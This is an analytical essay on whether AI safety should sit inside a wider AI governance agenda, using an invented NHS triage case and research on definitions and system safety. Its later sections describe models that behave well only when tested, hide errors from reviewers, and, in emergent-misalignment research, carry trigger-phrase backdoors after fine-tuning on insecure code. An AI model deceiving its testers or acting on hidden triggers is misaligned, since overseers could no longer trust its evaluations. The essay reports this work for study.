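# Whether AI safety belongs inside a wider AI governance agenda that also covers development and use

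## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. AI governance is the wider work of steering the technology through law, policy, standards and custom. Researchers and governments disagree about how the two should fit together. Some hold that safety should be one part of a wide agenda, because nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without looking at how its makers built it, who deployed it and what people do with it. Others hold that safety needs its own definition, experts and institutions, because an agenda that covers everything will give too little time to the few hazards that could kill very large numbers of people. The choice affects who tests AI systems, who pays for the tests and what ministers discuss when they meet.

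### A triage assistant in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital in England buys an AI assistant for its emergency department. When a patient arrives, a nurse types in the age, the complaint and the vital signs, and the assistant proposes one of five levels of urgency. The firm that sells the assistant licensed a general language model, which can also write code and translate letters, rather than training its own. The model came from a large AI company. The firm wrote instructions for it, tested it on old cases and connected it to the hospital's records system. One evening the assistant rates a man with tearing back pain as low urgency. The nurse, who has thirty people waiting, accepts the rating, and the man collapses before a doctor sees him.

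Four parties might be held responsible for that. The AI company trained a model that misjudged the symptoms. The firm that sold the assistant chose that model and wrote its instructions. The hospital gave the assistant to overstretched staff, and the regulator allowed the product onto the market.

The patient is invented, but the product is realistic. The European Commission lists AI that ranks patients in emergency departments, without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis, as an example of a "high-risk" system under the EU's AI Act. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models on the records of 39,375 emergency cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, comparing their urgency levels with those of the physicians on duty. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect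 agreement, 0 is agreement no better than chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at 0.467, and the "Instant" version of GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.176. The models were also asked which patients needed admission. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek wrongly recommended admission three to five times as often as they missed one, while the "Thinking" version of GPT-5 more often erred by recommending discharge for people whom the physicians had admitted.

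So a firm that chose its model by price would be making a clinical decision, perhaps without noticing. The figures are a poor guide to any product on sale in late 2026, because the models date from 2025, all of them got the same untuned instructions, and the results were measured by physicians' judgement rather than by what later happened to the patients. But they are decent evidence that some of the danger comes from the choice of model, which is made before the hospital signs anything.

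England already has a partial answer to who is responsible. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who must manage clinical risk from design to delivery and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the care organisations that deploy and use the systems. Under the guidance in the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must give the hospital its safety case report, which lists the risks it found, the controls it built in and any controls it has left to the hospital. The hospital must then work out how its own staff will use the system and what local risks follow. The manufacturer and the hospital therefore share responsibility, but the company that trained the general model, and never dealt with the hospital, fits neither role well.

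The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, ran a call for evidence for a national commission on AI in healthcare. It received 761 responses, and 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the figure reflects the views of people already interested in the issue. One of their worries is that clinicians will become "liability sinks", who take the blame for software failures they could not realistically have managed, as the nurse in the example might. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors and so has a stake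 in the matter, welcomed the commission's recognition of that risk but regretted that it made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law.

### Development, deployment, use and governance

*Development* is everything people do to make a system before its release, including training, testing and the developer's internal use of it. *Deployment* is putting the system into service in a product, an organisation or a public setting, as when the hospital switches the assistant on. *Use* is what people and organisations then do with it, as when the nurse types four words where the designers expected forty, overrides the score, or stops reading it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler two-phase model of development and deployment, and counts running the model on real tasks as part of deployment. Separating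 use from deployment helps in the hospital case because managers control the deployment and nurses mostly control the use.

A *developer* builds the general model. A *deployer* adapts the model or puts it into service for a purpose, so the selling firm and the hospital are both deployers. A deployer can also do development work, as the selling firm does when it tunes and tests the assistant. The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. Its *Article 3* defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. It defines a "deployer" as an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under these definitions, the AI company and the selling firm are both providers, and only the hospital is a deployer.

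Sastry and colleagues use Hua and Belfield's (2021) definition of *AI governance* as the study or practice of the local and global systems that govern or should govern AI research, development, deployment and use. These systems include norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. This definition is broad enough to make one version of the dispute trivial. For example, a law that requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities is both a safety measure and AI governance. Laboratory research on how to train a model that does not deceive its users is also safety work, but it is governance only in the sense that rules and budgets affect it. The disagreement worth having is about how people should organise the work, whatever they call it.

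*AI safety* has a narrow and a broad sense, and people disagree about which to use. In the narrow sense, it means work to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems, especially through misbehaviour, loss of control or grave misuse. In the broad sense, it means all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. The death in the waiting room is a safety issue in the broad sense. It would count in the narrow sense only if it were a sign of a much larger problem, such as a fault in a general model that thousands of hospitals relied on.

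### Three claims that people run together

Dash, Choudaha and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising AI Safety*, use the broad sense and follow risks through five stages, from planning and data collection to the period after deployment. In a note to readers, two officers of the German foundation that paid for the work write that AI safety, security and ethics "often overlap and cannot be treated separately". The sentence sounds like a single claim, but "treated" could refer to the researcher who studies a system, to the minister who draws up an agenda or to the parliament that sets up an agency. There are three claims here:

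- The *claim about analysis*: nobody can understand or assess the safety of AI without studying development and use.
- The *claim about agendas*: policy forums and programmes should treat safety, development and use together.
- The *claim about institutions*: the same law, agency or team should be responsible for safety, development and use.

None of these claims entails another. For example, a health official could fully accept the claim about analysis and reject the claim about institutions without contradicting herself. She might think that a test of the triage assistant is worthless unless somebody watches nurses work with it on a busy night. She might still want the testers to sit in a separate safety regulator, because she expects a body with a duty to spread AI through the hospitals to be lenient about bad results. Her regulator would have to study how nurses use the assistant, but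 it would not need to be in charge of that use, just as a coroner must understand how hospitals work but does not need to run them.

The two NHS standards come fairly close to her position. The manufacturer passes what it knows about the risks to the hospital, and each keeps its own duty. The example is imperfect because NHS England is reviewing both standards together, so the parties that carry out the safety work are separate but the bodies that oversee it are not.

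Whether safety depends on how AI is used is a separate question from whether one agency or agenda should cover both safety and use. The government of a small country with a dozen AI specialists might give all AI work to one agency because it cannot staff two, while believing that a laboratory can test a model well without considering how hospitals will use it. A diplomat might want safety and access to AI on the same agenda because governments that care mainly about access would otherwise stay at home. A scientist who is convinced that safety depends on use might still advise ministers who have only two days together to spend both days on one subject.

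Logically independent claims can still support one another in practice. If the people who test a model need to know how nurses use it, any barrier between testers and hospitals makes testing worse, and the harm grows with how much the testers need to know. But the case for a merged agency needs a further premise, that separate bodies will fail to pass on what they know and that a merged one will do better. That premise is about how organisations behave, and studying AI systems will not establish it.

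The British commission's report moves from a claim about analysis to one about regulation without noting the step. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* gives the commission's analytical claim, which is that AI products may perform differently in different settings and depend on the data, workflows, people and organisations around them. The commission's central conclusion was that regulation should become more proportionate, "lifecycle-based, and system-wide". A system-wide regime could be one regulator with authority over developers, sellers and hospitals, or several bodies that share evidence, and the observation about settings supports either.

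The question became practical in 2023, when governments in effect began to treat AI safety as a subject with its own staff. The United Kingdom held an international AI Safety Summit that November and set up an AI Safety Institute. In the United States, a presidential order of 30 October gave a new AI Safety Institute the task of developing standards for evaluating models. Later forums covered a wider subject, and the one in India in February 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit.

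### What would count as evidence

A system that passes tests on its own but fails when people use it, in ways the tests gave no reason to expect, would be evidence for the claim about analysis. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave ten medical scenarios to three models, and the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. They then asked 1,298 members of the British public to work through the scenarios, some with one of those models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did worse than people without one.

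The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, often because people had left out symptoms, and people then failed to include many of the correct suggestions in their answers. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures, and tests with simulated patients predicted them only weakly. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were old by the time the study appeared, and a triage nurse knows far better than a layman what to type, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to a hospital, though there is less reason to expect the problem itself to disappear.

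A hazard that testers could find and judge in the model alone, wherever it is deployed, would be evidence against the claim. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* distinguishes abilities that are probably dangerous in themselves, such as deceiving users to achieve a goal, from general skills such as reading and writing, whose danger depends on what people do with them. If that is right, the claim about analysis is true of a great many hazards but not all of them. The triage case makes the claim look stronger than it is, because nearly everything that can go wrong there depends on the setting. If a model instead did serious damage while its developer was still testing it, investigators would need to study development closely and could learn almost nothing from hospitals.

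The claim about agendas has to be tested against what forums and programmes produce. It gains support if joint treatment leads to decisions that separate meetings had missed, such as a promise by developers to tell hospitals about known weaknesses in a model. It loses support if safety commitments become fewer or vaguer as the list of subjects grows, or if they lose money and expert time. Comparisons over time can mislead, because a change of government can alter both the agenda and the commitments. The British commission will provide one test. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) gives it a joint mission to help patients benefit from safe and effective AI, support the government's ambition of making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and attract investment. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the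 government has not yet responded. If the government accepts the parts that speed adoption but delays the safety checks, that will count against joint agendas, though one case cannot decide much.

Evidence for the claim about institutions would include accidents from risks that neither of two bodies covered, and warnings that one office held and another never received. In the triage case, an investigator would ask whether the safety case report reached the hospital, whether anyone there read it, and whether the AI company knew of a weakness that the selling firm never heard about. Evidence against the claim would include merged bodies where the duty to promote a technology weakened the duty to police it, or where specialists in rare and severe hazards lost their posts to more routine work. AI agencies are too new to have a long record of either, so much of the evidence has to come from older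 industries.

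## Narrow and broad definitions of AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers and policymakers should use "AI safety" in the broad sense, so that work on bias and privacy belongs to the field as fully as work on human extinction. They say the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who gets its grants and whom a minister consults.

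### The argument for the broad sense

Under the *Safety Conception*, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Its proponents think that many safety researchers would accept this definition, but that these researchers often behave as if they held a different one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, first defined the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harms, then added that it was particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

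Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two rivals to their definition. The *Catastrophic Conception* limits AI safety, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The narrow sense is similar but also includes severe harm from existing systems. The *Engineering Conception* makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems, estimating how likely each one is and recommending ways to reduce the risk. It covers harm of any size but restricts the methods, which excludes philosophical arguments that intelligent machines would tend to seek power and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

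To choose between these definitions, they use what philosophers call conceptual engineering. They ask what people want a concept for, then which version of it would best serve those purposes. Their argument has five premises.

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the work that everybody already counts as AI safety belongs to one field. It should also help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The Safety Conception explains what unites the field. A philosopher who asks whether machines would seek power has little in common with an engineer who builds a detector for unusual inputs, except that both want to prevent harm.
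3. The narrower definitions leave out work that plainly belongs. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. The philosophy, for its part, isn't engineering.
4. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would let in projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would unite them with the rest.
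5. A field that follows the Safety Conception will choose projects and experts by how much harm they can prevent. A field that follows a narrower definition will pass over some useful projects and experts without considering their merits.

They conclude that the Safety Conception is the best one. The third premise is well supported. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained such material. A definition that puts the two outputs in different fields hides this common cause.

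The fifth premise is much weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend it by comparing three imaginary research communities, and they describe the broad one as ranking projects solely by expected harm reduction. A community that did this would naturally do well, but a broad definition can't make people rank projects that way. A real field with a broad remit might follow news coverage or fund whatever is easiest to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist, so a broad field with a single budget could drift towards present harms even when other work had more merit. Two well-run fields, one for catastrophes and one for everything else, might also do well if a sensible funder divided money between them, much as medicine does well with separate specialties.

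The better reasons for a broad definition are practical. Under the Catastrophic Conception, which defines AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, a researcher who experiments on today's models has to explain how her results bear on future ones before her work counts as safety. The people who add that explanation are mostly those who already believe a catastrophe is coming, so the field selects for people with that belief. A company could also claim to be committed to safety under this definition while resisting rules about the harm its products do now.

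They also respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority in a broad field. They say work on these risks would keep its priority if it deserved it, but they suspect it has no more merit than other kinds of work, which will not reassure anyone who had the worry.

Even the Safety Conception excludes much of AI governance. On this account, questions about who may legitimately exercise power through AI, or how to do justice to people AI has already harmed, mostly fall outside AI safety because they are not about preventing harm.

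### What safety researchers publish

If the Catastrophic Conception described the field accurately, catastrophe should dominate its papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential works added another 117. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow domain, and kept 383.

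They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where faulty or unusual data cause a model to make errors. Next, in descending order, were lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, adversarial attacks, and data that change over time. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which included the papers on extinction. Kasirzadeh wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that only "a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

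The review set out to cover every stage of a system's life but counted papers by risk, so the stages have to be inferred from the risk categories. Misspecification often begins in design, when somebody gets the requirements wrong. Bad labels and unsafe exploration are largely training problems. Attacks, changing data and poor monitoring matter most once a system is in service, and work on making a model forget particular data deals with removal. Researchers had evidently studied every stage. However, safety in the wider setting where a system is deployed, which is what mattered in the emergency department, appears only as one theme within the category on control.

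The review is weaker evidence of the field's breadth than it looks. Statisticians have long used "robust" to describe methods that cope with bad data, so a search for the word finds papers by people who would never call themselves AI safety researchers. One of the review's examples for outliers comes from the *Journal of Process Control*. The search also missed most preprints and all of the online forums where narrow-sense researchers discuss much of their work. It did not include "bias" or "fairness", so the breadth it found is mostly in engineering problems. People who want a broader field also disagree about what should unite it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs with aviation safety and drug safety as a part of technological safety, which is close to the Engineering Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject.

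In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) enlarged the safety sample to 1,780 papers, including work from 35 laboratories and other authors up to July 2025, and compared it with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. This time they described safety research as mainly an attempt to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do, and ethics research as a long effort against injustice and tangible harm. The two literatures shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. How broad AI safety looks seems to depend a lot on whose papers one counts.

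### Who decides what counts as safe

In *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety "inadequate to address critical questions". Their opening passage, reprinted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Their alternative, as Lazar summarises it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, is to study the risks of AI within the *sociotechnical systems* to which it belongs, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it operates.

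The question in their title points to a real gap. An engineer can measure how often a triage model rates a dangerous case as low urgency, but she can't determine by measurement how often is too often, or whether patients, doctors or the company should set the limit.

*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a meeting on the question that Lazar helped to organise at Stanford in November 2023. (Harding later co-wrote the defence of the Safety Conception.) Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT drew on a mathematical result that he and Simon Zhuang had proved. Suppose an agent cares about several independent things, and a machine maximises a measure that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually sacrifice the missing things so thoroughly that the outcome is arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards. Hadfield-Menell pointed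 out that the proof also holds if each thing matters to a different person. Anyone whose concern the designers omit will then end up worse off, not just miss the benefits. Audience members replied that the conclusion may fail if the things are not independent. If everyone in a hospital wants shorter queues, for instance, a patient whom nobody consulted may still gain.

Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which members of the public wrote the principles for a language model. Anthropic trained models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to rank possible answers, and its own researchers had written the earlier lists. For the experiment, a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and the organisers kept those with enough agreement. The public's list differed significantly from the company's.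 A model trained on it performed as well as one trained on the company's list and showed less bias on a standard test, although the differences were small. One objection from the audience was that requiring consensus favours majority opinion.

Who decides therefore matters, though the effect in this experiment was modest. The decision could also go to people other than a national sample. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training models with human feedback, proposes that people should negotiate safety criteria in the context of use, which in the triage case would mean asking the nurses and patients. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Few people want a say in whether a model should help make a plague, but somebody still has to decide how much useful biology it should refuse to teach to avoid doing so.

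### One word, several meanings

Perhaps the different groups don't need to agree on a definition. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls AI safety a *boundary object*, something several communities can work on together although each understands it differently. Wang compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a matter of safety, while SB 1047, a California bill the governor later vetoed, focused on mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "safety" to cover civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity, so people with very different worries could each find theirs in it.

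The vagueness that helps a coalition form can also hide what its members disagree about. In Wang's example, American limits on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but once officials describe them as a safety measure, people can easily forget that this rivalry may itself make a catastrophe more likely. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. They report that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which hinders a coordinated response.

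*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. It argues that in AI the word has since expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. On this account, extinction and injustice are both later additions to the meaning of safety.

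### The case for a narrow word

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, collects arguments against a broad definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Semafor that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to lend fairly are different projects and should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also concentrates on existential risk, recommended that people who mean deepfakes use that word rather than "AI safety".

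A narrow definition of AI safety has the advantage of precision. If a company announces that its image and text model has passed its safety tests, a minister needs to know whether the testers checked if the model would help someone make bioweapons or if it tends to draw every surgeon as a white man. These tests require different experts, and a good result on one is almost no evidence of a good result on the other.

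According to the article, some people in the industry also feared that if "safety" came to include bias and diversity, American conservatives would attack it as "woke AI" and work on preventing bioweapons would suffer too. Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and the company's critics had given this a lot of attention. Nelson replied that the broad meaning was the older one and that the British government had narrowed it. She added that action against harms such as consumer fraud against the elderly had some support in both parties. Vice President Harris had also taken a broad view in November 2023, when she called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Chen 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

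Later events bore out about half of the warning. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cited an image generator that had changed the race of the founding fathers. His administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's framework for AI risk. But it also called for testing advanced models for national-security dangers, including biological weapons, so officials could easily separate these dangers from the social issues they wanted to drop. By then the British and American governments had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. It is hard to know whether a narrower word would have survived, because the administration also thought safety rules held back industry.

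### Four cases

If a company's hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, only the broad sense of AI safety includes the problem. Even the Safety Conception covers only part of the case, because changing the tool to protect future applicants is safety work, while compensating a woman it has already rejected is a matter of justice. Traditional safety science would leave out the whole case, since losing a job offer doesn't harm anyone's health or property in the usual sense.

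A model that deceives its testers by behaving well only when it detects a test is a central case of AI safety in the narrow sense. It also falls under the broad sense, because research on it aims to prevent harm, even if nobody has yet suffered any. Such deception matters for the hiring tool too, because a clean bias audit proves little if the underlying model can recognise an audit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that researchers want to see inside models both to catch deception and to find discrimination that a model's outputs alone don't reveal.

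Job losses are the hardest case for the broad definition. Suppose a translation agency replaces forty translators with a model that works as advertised. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include economic harms in AI safety, but they also say that safety work assumes the outcome in question is a harm, and that work challenging this assumption often falls outside the field. People disagree about whether the forty lost jobs are a harm to prevent or a loss worth accepting for cheaper translation, and the definition doesn't settle that disagreement. The narrow definition leaves the case to labour ministries and unions, which have long dealt with automation.

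The narrow sense works least well for the chatbot case. Suppose a lonely fifteen-year-old confides in a chatbot for months, it encourages his despair, and he kills himself. The broad sense includes his death, as would any safety engineer. The narrow sense covers "severe" harm from advanced systems that misbehave, and his death seems to qualify. But people who use the narrow sense usually judge severity by total damage, so a single death doesn't count until someone finds out how many other teenagers had similar conversations, which won't happen unless it is someone's job to look. The cause may also interest narrow-sense researchers, since a chatbot that learned to agree with people because agreement got high ratings has learned the wrong goal.

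### What a definition can settle

If a foundation's charter restricts its grants to AI safety, the definition determines whether it can fund a study of the teenager's chatbot. If a law gives an institute powers over AI safety without defining the term, the institute and its critics will argue about how far those powers extend until a court or a minister decides.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also conclude from their definition that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The definition doesn't establish this, because a single field can have specialized institutions, as medicine has cancer hospitals. A better reason to merge the teams would be evidence that separate ones lose arguments with management that a joint team would win.

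Albergotti makes the same inference in the other direction. He asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain unemployed workers and cut carbon emissions. He suggests that it would be overloaded, and so AI should not have one blanket term for all its effects. But the United States kept that agency's job manageable without a narrow vocabulary. It gave workplace discrimination to a different agency, although "protecting workers" describes what both do. The comparison is a good argument for limited mandates, and it applies equally if everyone uses "AI safety" in the broad sense.

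Agendas are looser still. A summit that defines safety narrowly can still hold a session on jobs under another heading.

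## The technical argument: safety depends on how a system is built and how it is used

Whichever sense of "AI safety" people prefer, somebody still has to find out whether a particular system is safe. According to the claim about analysis, nobody can do that without studying how people made the system and what other people do with it. The main technical argument for this comes from engineers who study accidents:

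1. Harm from AI arises from interactions among a model, other software, users and organisations.
2. Safety is the control of such harm.
3. A test of a model alone leaves out the other software, the users and the organisations.
4. Therefore a test of a model alone cannot establish that an AI system is safe.

The third premise is close to a definition, so any objection has to be to the first two. Even if both are true, the conclusion is weaker than the claim about analysis. It gives a reason to study use but not development, because a tester could watch nurses use a triage assistant without asking how the model was trained. The conclusion also applies only to good test results. If a model explains to a stranger how to make a nerve agent, the tester has found a danger without knowing who will use the model.

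### An accident without a broken part

The first two premises come from *system safety*, a branch of engineering in which engineers look for hazards in a whole system, including its operators and managers, and remove or control those hazards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, did much to extend it to software. She argues that engineers could once prevent most accidents by making parts more reliable, because most accidents began with a part that broke. Software doesn't wear out. It usually does what its specification requires, and people get hurt because the specification was wrong for the situation.

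One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. The lander's legs stayed folded during the journey and sprang open on the way down. Sensors in the legs signalled contact with the ground, but the jolt of opening could make them send a brief false signal. Engineers expected this, and it didn't mean that anything was wrong with the legs. The software was meant to shut down the engines when the sensors reported a landing. Investigators concluded that it had most likely treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, but they couldn't confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent.

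If it is right, the legs, the sensors and the software all worked as specified, and the hazard arose only from their combination. The software's requirements did not mention the false signal, so testing the software against them would have found no fault.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied this reasoning to AI in February 2025, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). The paper responds to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI to inform governments. Dobbe objects that the experts defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs and defined a "system" as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, without the users. In his view, they were discussing reliability, meaning how consistently a model gives acceptable outputs. Testers can measure reliability in a model, but Dobbe argues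 that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of technology, people and rules.

Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate facial recognition can help somebody persecute a minority, so reliability isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, since aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, yet flights stay safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. The forecast is the better example. People who misuse facial recognition get what they want from it, so only someone who already uses "safety" in the broad sense would call that a safety failure. The forecast example shows that good design can make an unreliable component safe to use, which any engineer could accept.

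Dobbe goes much further, writing that nobody can make any claim about safety without a context and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical jobs, he prefers simpler, purpose-built models that engineers can understand.

This is too strong, because engineers do make useful claims about components whose final setting they don't know. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a component before anyone has chosen the car. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and shows that the component is safe if they hold. The carmaker then checks whether those assumptions hold for its car. The NHS standards for health software divide the work in much the same way.

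The list of assumptions is hard to write for a general AI model. The maker of a braking chip can describe every car that might use it in a few pages, but a company whose model drafts letters, writes code and ranks patients cannot foresee most of its uses. Dobbe is therefore right that an unconditional safety certificate for a general model would be nearly worthless. Evidence about the model can still be useful. For example, a hospital would learn something from a statement that the developer tested the model only in English and assumed that a clinician would read every answer.

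### What a model cannot know about its user

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about crime rather than accidents. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) starts with the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text of such an email is ordinary office prose about a deadline, and the harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A developer would therefore have to stop its model from writing any emails to keep it from writing phishing emails.

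Disinformation works in much the same way. The essay cites research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading stories on social media had about fifty times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could get accurate summaries from a model that never wrote a false sentence, then add the misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse, such as email filters, belong mostly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. They also think it is easier to catch a malicious customer by reviewing hundreds of requests from one account than to make a model judge each request as it arrives.

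The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say the essay is mainly about misuse and that its reasoning applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They set aside people's overreliance on flawed medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense. The triage assistant is close to that case, so the essay gives only modest support to the idea that the assistant's safety depends on the hospital.

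They also allow exceptions for misuse. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so a developer should train its models to refuse requests for it. The essay at first treated intimate images of people who hadn't consented as another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in the image consented. But they added that many developers sensibly make their models refuse all requests for nudes, because the public loses little as a result.

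That correction suggests that a defence inside the model is worth having if few innocent people want what it blocks. This is a better test than whether an output is harmful in itself. Blocking all emails fails it. Narayanan and Kapoor think blocking help with biological weapons fails too, because a model that could give no help to a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. That is true of complete protection, but a developer could choose partial protection. Hardly anyone has an innocent need for instructions on making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and a model that refused to give them would still be useful to nearly every biologist.

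### One model and two jobs

An example with invented figures shows how safety depends on the setting. Suppose a hospital uses the same model to draft letters and to triage patients, 100,000 times each, and the model errs in 1 per cent of uses. Staff check every output. A clerk reading letters at her desk catches 95 per cent of the errors, while a nurse with thirty people waiting catches 40 per cent.

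| | Drafting letters | Triaging patients |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors by the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that staff catch | 95% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 600 |

The number of errors that get through is the number of uses, times the model's error rate, times the share of errors that staff miss. A test of the model measures only the error rate, so it would give the same result for both jobs, although twelve times as many errors get through in triage. The difference in harm is probably more than twelvefold, because a mistake in a letter is rarely fatal.

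Model tests are useful because the model's error rate affects how many errors get through. If the developer halves that rate, 300 errors get through in triage instead of 600. The hospital can achieve the same by giving nurses enough time to catch 70 per cent of errors. To get triage down to 50 by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about 0.08 per cent. A hospital needs to know both the error rate and the share of errors its nurses catch to decide which improvement to pay for.

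In practice, nurses may check less carefully when the model is seldom wrong. If the developer halved the error rate and the nurses then caught only 20 per cent of errors, 400 would get through, and the hospital would lose a third of the benefit it expected. A model's error rate also depends partly on what people type, as Bean and colleagues found.

The example also assumes that the model doesn't make its errors where reviewers are least likely to look. A model that hid its mistakes this way could have an excellent error rate in tests and a catch rate near zero in service. To find out whether a model does this, an assessor would have to look at how people made it.

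### Hazards that begin in training

People who monitor only how a model is used may see the effects of a training fault in many places and never learn the cause. The clearest experimental examples concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how it behaves on unrelated subjects.

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without saying so. They then asked the new model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave advice that could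 have injured the person asking. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

In one variation of the training, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had said he needed it for a computer security class. This didn't produce the broad change, so the insecure code alone was not the cause. In the original training, it apparently mattered that the user didn't know the code was insecure. In another variation, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed it.

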